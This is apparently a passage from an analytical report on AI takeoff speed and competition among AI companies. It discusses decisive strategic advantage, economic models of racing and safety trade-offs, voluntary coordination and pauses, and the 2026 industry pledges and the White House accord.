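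A secret is harder for nine companies to keep than for one. If each has a 10% chance of leaking the coalition's work to the leader in a given year, the chance that none does is only 39%. Kokotajlo adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. In a sense it would, but nine companies would share that advantage, which is very different from a single company's board controlling it.

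### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Kokotajlo argues from military history that even a short lead might give one project a decisive advantage. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years' worth would take 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length might be enough. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, even without a sudden jump in AI.

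The historical claim is debatable, and he says he is no historian. One commenter pointed out that the Germany of 1939 would have run short of fuel and other supplies in the world of 1910. The commenter also cited Afghanistan, where American forces had weapons roughly 30 years ahead of their opponents' but the war still ended in political defeat.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself points out a more basic mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival learns 100 a year, the project's lead is one year. If the rival starts learning 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks.

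He compares two projects that keep everything to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other and both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car starts and over 100 metres apart ten seconds later, though the gap in time is still three seconds. Public research is like a strong wind behind both cars, and if most of their acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in time shrinks.

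If research speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead is worth 40 months of progress at the earlier pace. This is true only if the lead still lasts four months after the speed-up, which depends on where the speed-up comes from.

| What happens to a four-month lead | Lead in time afterwards | Worth in progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 4 months | 4 months |
| Shared progress makes everyone ten times faster at once | 12 days | 4 months |
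| Each project becomes ten times faster when its own AI reaches a certain level | 4 months | 40 months |

When everyone speeds up together, the follower still has to find the same missing ideas but finds them ten times faster. In the last row, the leader reaches the crucial level first and works at the higher speed for four months while the follower is still approaching that level at the old speed. By the time the follower speeds up too, the leader is ahead by what would have taken 40 months at the old speed.

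The computing needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, a project four months ahead of its rival needs 27% less computing to train an equally good model. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would mean it needed only about a twenty-third as much computing as its rival. Those four months would then bring as much progress as 40 months at the present pace. On Epoch AI's index, which is rising by 14 points a year, that is 47 points, more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to the best model of June 2026.

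Kokotajlo concluded that his argument came close to supporting the opposite of his original claim. The more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for one project to keep its lead in time. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He reports that Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. They disagreed mainly about companies. Kokotajlo thinks a company could gain power over a government from within, for example by using AI for lobbying, without defeating it in a war.

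### Does AI research feed on itself?

All of this depends on how much better AI speeds up AI research. The standard research equation gives a condition for progress to accelerate even if the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Research effort I is then proportional to the level of software A, and the growth rate of A is

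θ × A^(−β) × A^λ = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the extra researchers can't make up for it, and progress slows. The ratio λ/β is usually called r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

US productivity data put r at about 0.27, well below the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress, but software may be different. Forethought's 2025 analysis put r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. At the high end of that range, progress would accelerate rapidly, and at the low end it would slow fairly quickly. The analysis gave a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

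The value of r also affects the gap between projects. Suppose two isolated projects follow the same path four months apart, and each project's software efficiency takes about six months to double at first. Each later doubling could take 20% less time than the one before (r above 1), the same time (r = 1), or 25% more (r below 1). The table gives the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's.

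| | At the start | After the follower's fifth doubling | After its eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get quicker | 1.6 times | 5 times | 140 times |
| Doublings take the same time | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Doublings get slower | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

The lead is four months in every cell. As Bostrom points out, a second project that has already begun its takeoff can follow exactly the same path as the leader and still be hopelessly behind for a while. But Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to run close to the limits of the available hardware. If the leader reaches such a limit and gets no more chips, the follower reaches it too, four months later. A large gap would then be temporary, and how much it mattered would depend on what the leader did while ahead.

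The equation leaves out experiments, which most of the researchers in Forethought's interviews saw as the main constraint. If they are right and experiments depend on chips, a project with slightly better AI can't get far ahead of one with as many chips. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five big American developers had access to less than three times as many chips as the smallest.

### Measuring how much research AI does

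Developers can measure automation by how much of their code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes without help, or how much longer the same work would have taken people. These measures can differ widely. For example, an AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment and waited just as long for the results.

If AI does a share p of the research instantly and people do the rest no faster than before, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That makes it twice as fast at 50% automation and ten times as fast at 90%. This assumes that the tasks are done one after another.

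Under this formula, a company that has automated 30% of its research works only 14% faster than one that has automated 20%. If they have automated 90% and 80%, the first works twice as fast, and at 95% and 80% it works four times as fast. Differences in automation may therefore have little effect on the lead early on, but a large effect near full automation. In the hoarding model, the lead grows without limit once the leader is five times as productive as each rival, which here would take 96% automation against 80%.

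AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a small example of the feedback loop. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs and then tests them automatically. By Google's own figures, it made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of the whole job. Outsiders wrote open-source versions of the method within weeks, so the general idea spread quickly even though Google kept the improved training code to itself.

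People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is poor evidence of how useful they are now, but it is still a good reason to be careful with estimates of research speed that come from a company's staff.

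The gap between projects also depends on who can use the AI that does the research. If the leader sells access to its best model as soon as the model is finished, rivals can use it for their own research, and the speed-up spreads almost as fast as their budgets allow. If the leader first uses the model privately for four months, it gets four months of faster research that nobody else has.

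## Does rivalry make projects go faster, and what changes if they coordinate?

So far, this report has treated each project's effort as fixed, whether as a budget, a stock of chips or a yearly output of innovations. But companies choose how hard to push, and the choice depends partly on who else is in the race. A new rival could speed up takeoff without discovering anything, by frightening the others into working faster. It could also slow the others down if they conclude that they probably won't win.

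Economists first studied this question in races for patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models several identical firms that each pay a sum at the start. The more a firm pays, the more likely it is to finish in any given month, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. When more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win. The first success still comes sooner on average, because the extra firms more than make up for the smaller budgets.

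Suppose, for example, that a firm must spend four times as much to double its monthly chance of success, and that the race is short enough to ignore discounting. With two firms, each spends 12.5% of the prize's value. With five, each spends 8%, so total spending rises from 25% of the prize to 40%. The average wait for the first success halves. Most of this speedup comes from having more firms. If the five firms had split the two firms' original budget, the wait would still have fallen by 37%, because smaller budgets achieve more per dollar in this example and the firms' luck is independent. Real AI projects share much of their luck, so adding more of them would shorten the wait less.

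Loury also found that firms in such a race spend more than is best for society. Each firm ignores how its own spending lowers the others' chances of winning, and too many firms enter.

In Loury's model, firms pay once and never react to one another. If firms can watch each other's progress, one that falls behind may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) shows that a very small lead can be enough to keep others out of a race, even when a follower would have had some chance of winning. Vigorous competition can return if followers can leapfrog the leader. AI has looked more like a race with leapfrogging, since Google and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken each other and neither has given up.

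### Cutting corners to finish first

An AI project may be able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams of varying skill. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

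Teams take more risks when skill varies less. If skill ranges from 0 to 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as going from the least skilled team to the most skilled, but if it ranges from 0 to 10, dropping them is worth only a tenth of that gap. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

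| What each team knows | Skill 0 to 1: two teams | Five teams | Skill 0 to 10: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except in races where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams take risks in those races, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

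The model does not include time, so it gives no dates. But its teams cut corners on safety to finish first, so the level of danger roughly indicates how much they are rushing. The model also suggests that teams would be more careful if they knew less about each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), finds that this result depends on assuming that the team with the highest score is certain to win. If a small advantage improves a team's odds without guaranteeing a win, public knowledge of every team's abilities often makes the race safer, because teams that see they are far apart compete less.

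Depending on the model, extra rivals can make the race less reckless. In a contest studied by the Vanderbilt economist Polborn (2025), danger arises only with at least two competitors, but each one beyond the second makes the players less reckless, possibly because each player then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to gain from taking risks.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in calendar time. In the model, takeoff starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each project has its own chips, and its computing power doubles every six months. The project chooses what share of that computing power to spend on research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. Quadrupling the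 computing power spent on research doubles the speed of research (a parallel exponent λ of 0.5). Better AI also speeds up research, tenfold between the start and end of takeoff.

Faster projects are more dangerous because safety knowledge builds up with time. In Gan's baseline, one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability by 64%. A slower project therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, though it also spends longer there, which adds some danger. A catastrophe at any project wipes out the value of all of them.

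If there is no catastrophe, one project wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a project's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. With Gan's numbers, a one-year head start over a rival multiplies a project's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

A project deciding whether to arrive one month earlier has to compare a cost with two gains. Let V be the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes, with danger measured as the total of the monthly hazard rates. Each of N equal projects accounts for one Nth of the danger, so a project that arrives a month sooner adds V/N. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its money sooner. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Here κ (kappa) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake for the projects. A project speeds up until the cost equals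 the gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In Gan's baseline, V rises as projects put more into research. A larger right-hand side therefore means a faster race.

If all the projects instead follow a common rule, which sets the same research share for each to maximise their combined value, they arrive together. Speed then doesn't improve any project's odds, and the rule accounts for all of the danger. The condition becomes V = r.

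With three projects, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, racing projects stop speeding up when V reaches 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, while projects under a common rule stop at 0.25%. Each racing project therefore accepts a month's delay only if it would remove 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

| | Required V, per month | Research share | Takeoff length | Chance of catastrophe |
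|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing projects | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing projects | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing projects | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing projects | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third project shortens the takeoff by almost ten months, but adding a fifth changes nothing because the projects already spend everything on research except the 5% for safety.

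The race is this fast only because projects compete for the prize and each disregards the danger it causes to others. If the prize didn't depend on speed, takeoff would take 55 months. If each project took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, its research share would be 3.1%, and takeoff would take about 37 months by Gan's formula.

### How far to trust the numbers

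The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing projects would choose the 50% research share, and then picked the value of κ that makes them do so. The model can therefore suggest how the takeoff would change with a different number of projects or a common rule, but it gives no independent reason to expect an 18-month takeoff with three projects.

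These results depend on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule allows twelve times as much research, and takeoff under it would take about 48 months by Gan's formula. The length of the takeoff also affects how hard projects race. With κ unchanged, rivalry would make a fast takeoff faster and a slow one slightly slower. If AI research is so easy that a 50% share would finish the takeoff in nine months, the projects choose a 95% share and finish in seven. If a 50% share would need 36 months, they choose 33% and take 39.

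The result that more projects race harder also depends on how danger grows with their number. In the table, total danger at a given research share is the same for any number of projects, so each project causes less of it as more join. Gan also tries giving each project a fixed amount of danger. The required V is then about 7.5% a month for two projects, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 5.4% for ten. Beyond three projects, research shares can fall as more join, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one project to five, because more projects are causing it.

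A bigger weakness is that Gan's projects don't need customers. They lose no staff or investors when they cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, and no revenue when they raise it to 95%. A real company that spent 95% on research would have little computing power left to serve customers. Because real companies need to earn money, their research shares should be less extreme than those in the table, and so less sensitive to the number of rivals.

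### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each new project brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and lets firms divide them between speed and safety. When there are more firms, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety, which raises both total speed and the chance that AGI is disastrous when it arrives.

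Splitting a fixed research budget among more projects wastes some of it on duplicated work. But if those projects compete harder, they may move enough money from safety to capabilities to make up for the waste, in which case the split wouldn't slow progress.

Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how these effects might combine. Suppose the industry's total number of chips is fixed at what three projects would have, and each project keeps the research share in the table. Two projects would have more chips each and take about 25 months. Three would take about 18, four 16 and five 17. Ten projects with a 95% research share would take about 21. Adding rivals shortens the time at first, but once research shares can't go any higher, dividing the chips further only slows everyone down. In reality the research shares would change too, and projects that shared findings would lose less from dividing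 the chips.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, AGI becomes so dangerous that a firm should expect to lose by reaching it, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

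Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

### When can rivals agree to go slower?

Many people describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, though they could have had 3.

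Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner, and that winning may not bring control over everyone else. If being the only one to race is worth less than 3 points, each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms in this position can hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what is safe, but if it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own ability and fall with its rival's.

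Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 35% and lowers its rival's by about 18%, and that safety advances half as fast as a firm can race. For simplicity, let the hazard rate be the same at any distance beyond the safe level. If the hazard rate is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a slower pace, because the growth they would give up is worth more than the danger they would avoid. Above 15%, racing forever is not stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by slowing down for a while. Between 5% and 15%, both racing and a slower pace are stable. The firms would be better off at the slower pace, but if each expects the other to race, they both race.

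Two industries with the same number of firms, the same technology and the same danger could therefore have takeoffs of very different lengths. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced 80% as fast as a firm can race, the limits in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%.

A firm may also cheat by developing a better model in secret. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when the firm deploys it, which happens some time after the firm builds it. At an intermediate level of danger, the agreement holds only if this delay is short enough. With a discount rate of 12% a year and a hazard rate of 6%, the firms in the example can keep to a slower pace if the delay is no more than about 17 months. With a hazard rate of 5.2%, the limit is about three and a half months. Once the danger is high enough, the firms can keep to the slower pace however long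 the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research. In their model, secrecy does harm even if neither firm is ahead, because the possibility of secret progress can push both back into a race. In earlier arguments about hoarding, secrecy mattered because it helped a leader pull away.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary agreements. In Gan's model, a pledge to go slowly doesn't last because each project would gain by speeding up again. The pledge fails mainly because Gan's projects choose one research share for the whole takeoff and can't punish a rival for breaking its word, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond at once. Real companies are somewhere in between, since they can see each other's released models and, roughly, each other's data centres, but seldom what share of a rival's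 chips goes to research.

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. An agreement among ten firms would be harder to keep, since any one could break it and each would have nine others to watch.

### If projects coordinate, how many are there?

So far, we have discussed smoothness assuming that projects make separate decisions. If several agree on a pace, a forecaster should count them as one when estimating how long takeoff will last. Gan's three projects take almost four times as long under a common rule as when they race, so the number of projects alone would be a poor guide.

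Projects under a common rule can still make different discoveries. Three companies might each limit research to the same share of their chips but try different training methods. If one method failed, the others would still be useful, so good and bad luck in their discoveries would still average out. But any decision to stop, restart or abandon the agreement would affect all three at once. If the agreement raised the correlation between their yearly progress from 0.5 to 0.9, the effective number of projects would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1.

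When projects move together because of an agreement, rather than because they use the same methods, the companies can suddenly end it. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the chance that the agreement breaks down, as well as the pace of progress while it lasts.

Projects can also coordinate by sharing findings. In the averaging model, sharing made the frontier advance faster and more smoothly. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. If every project publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each project's research also advances the whole field, so each project has to take into account the danger its research adds at every project. The condition becomes V = r, as under a common rule, and the takeoff takes 69 months.

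The two results differ because the averaging model holds effort fixed and Gan lets it change. If three projects pooled their research and each kept its research share at 50%, Gan's formula would give a takeoff of about 12.5 months instead of 18. It gives 69 months only if the projects respond to publication by cutting research almost to nothing. Companies that cared about revenue from customers would be unlikely to cut it that far, so complete sharing could easily make takeoff faster.

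Sharing in practice is also far from complete. Gan points out that a project that delays publishing keeps its head start until it publishes, that private research restores the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic projects publish. Open-weight developers such as Z.ai publish trained models, which is less than publishing every finding immediately.

### One project slows down

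A company can also slow down on its own and hope that others follow. In Gan's calculation, if one of three racing projects cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a common rule would achieve.

The effect on takeoff speed is even smaller. By Gan's formula, the restrained project would need 69 months, but the other two would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. One project's restraint therefore delays the first arrival by about two months.

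Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. UChicago Harris reports that their model implies competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, and that all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is large compared with the rest of what a project stands to keep, rivals slow down a little, and if it is small, they speed up. The model's baseline is exactly at the threshold between the two. Since nobody has measured the prize, we can't use either model to predict how a real company's rivals would respond.

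### Steeper progress after a pause

Coordination can make a takeoff longer without making it smoother. Gan notes that computing power keeps growing even if projects slow down, so a slow project reaches each later level of ability with more chips than a fast one would have had. The table shows when projects reach each stage under Gan's formulas. The ability scale is arbitrary, so the table is useful for comparing rows.

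| | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing projects | 11 months | 15 months | 17 months | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| Two racing projects | 19 months | 24 months | 26 months | 28 months | 3.7 months |
| Common rule | 57 months | 64 months | 67 months | 69 months | 4.7 months |

The common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff, but fewer than two of them come in the second half of the distance. Progress would be slow for more than five years, and then the remaining half would take under five months. A straight-line forecast from the first few years would be further off than the same forecast made in a race.

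This happens because the rule fixes research's share of computing power while the total doubles every six months, so even 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot of computing power. With these numbers, the second half can't take longer than about 4.8 months, however small the fixed share. A rule that reduced the share over time, or limited the number of chips, could spread progress more evenly.

A complete pause has a similar effect. Suppose three projects stop research at the start of the takeoff, keep buying chips, and then race at a 50% share.

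| Length of the pause | Takeoff once research restarts | Delay to the final date |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, because research then starts with four times the computing power. If the projects had also stopped adding chips during the pause, the takeoff would still last 18 months afterward and would end a full year later. A failed agreement is similar to a pause. If three projects followed the common rule for two years and then went back to racing, they would complete almost the whole takeoff in about six months.

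Steeper progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous, because safety research can continue during the pause. In Gan's model, this research helps enough that a slower start greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. But governments, courts and employers would have less time to react to each new ability once progress restarted, so it would matter a lot to them whether the pause had produced useful preparation or only more chips.

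The six-month doubling time is also an assumption, though not an extreme one. It means a fourfold increase each year, which is how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing. During a long pause, investors might stop paying for chips that companies couldn't use for research, which would weaken the later acceleration.

Delaying the release of models has a different effect, because only people outside the companies would see a jump. If companies kept training but released nothing for six months, the best public model would stay the same and then improve by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index in one step.

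### Pledges and agreements in 2026

Several AI companies and their employees called for a slower pace in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Signing it didn't commit the employees' companies to anything.

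In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. This was closer to an agreement on pace, because the heads of several leading projects were publicly endorsing the same aim. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such statements might help companies in the intermediate range of danger expect restraint from one another. But endorsing the aim doesn't set how fast each company may go or give the others a way to know if it goes faster.

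The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

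Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by arriving first. It might speed the race up slightly. If safety's share of computing power rose from 5% to 25% at all three projects in the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the projects would respond by raising research's share from 50% to 75%. By Gan's formula, the takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 16. Real companies would probably respond less, since a response that large would leave no computing power for customers. The accord's text raises the possibility of turning its four steps into law, which would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

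Cancelling a model's release doesn't by itself slow the research behind the next one. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but the decision applied only to that model, and OpenAI released its next model in November.

| Step in 2026 | Does it limit how fast projects go? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | No, it asks for tools that could | No |
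| Amodei's proposal, September | That is its aim | No |
| White House Accord, September | No, it covers safety controls and audits | No, it is voluntary |
| OpenAI cancels a release, September | It holds back one model | Only OpenAI, by its own choice |

So none of these steps limits the pace of development. There is also no sign of a slowdown in Epoch AI's index, where the best score is still above the trend line, though a few months would be too short to detect a small one.

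One practical obstacle to a binding limit on pace is competition law, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that under US guidance, joint research and standard-setting are judged case by case. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics of pacing have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

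Another obstacle is that only some of the leading developers signed the accord. Of the four developers within six months of the top of Epoch AI's index in August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Moonshot and Alibaba did not. If a future agreement set a common pace for the same signatories, forecasters could reasonably treat the American companies among them as one project when estimating speed, but would still have to count the Chinese developers separately.
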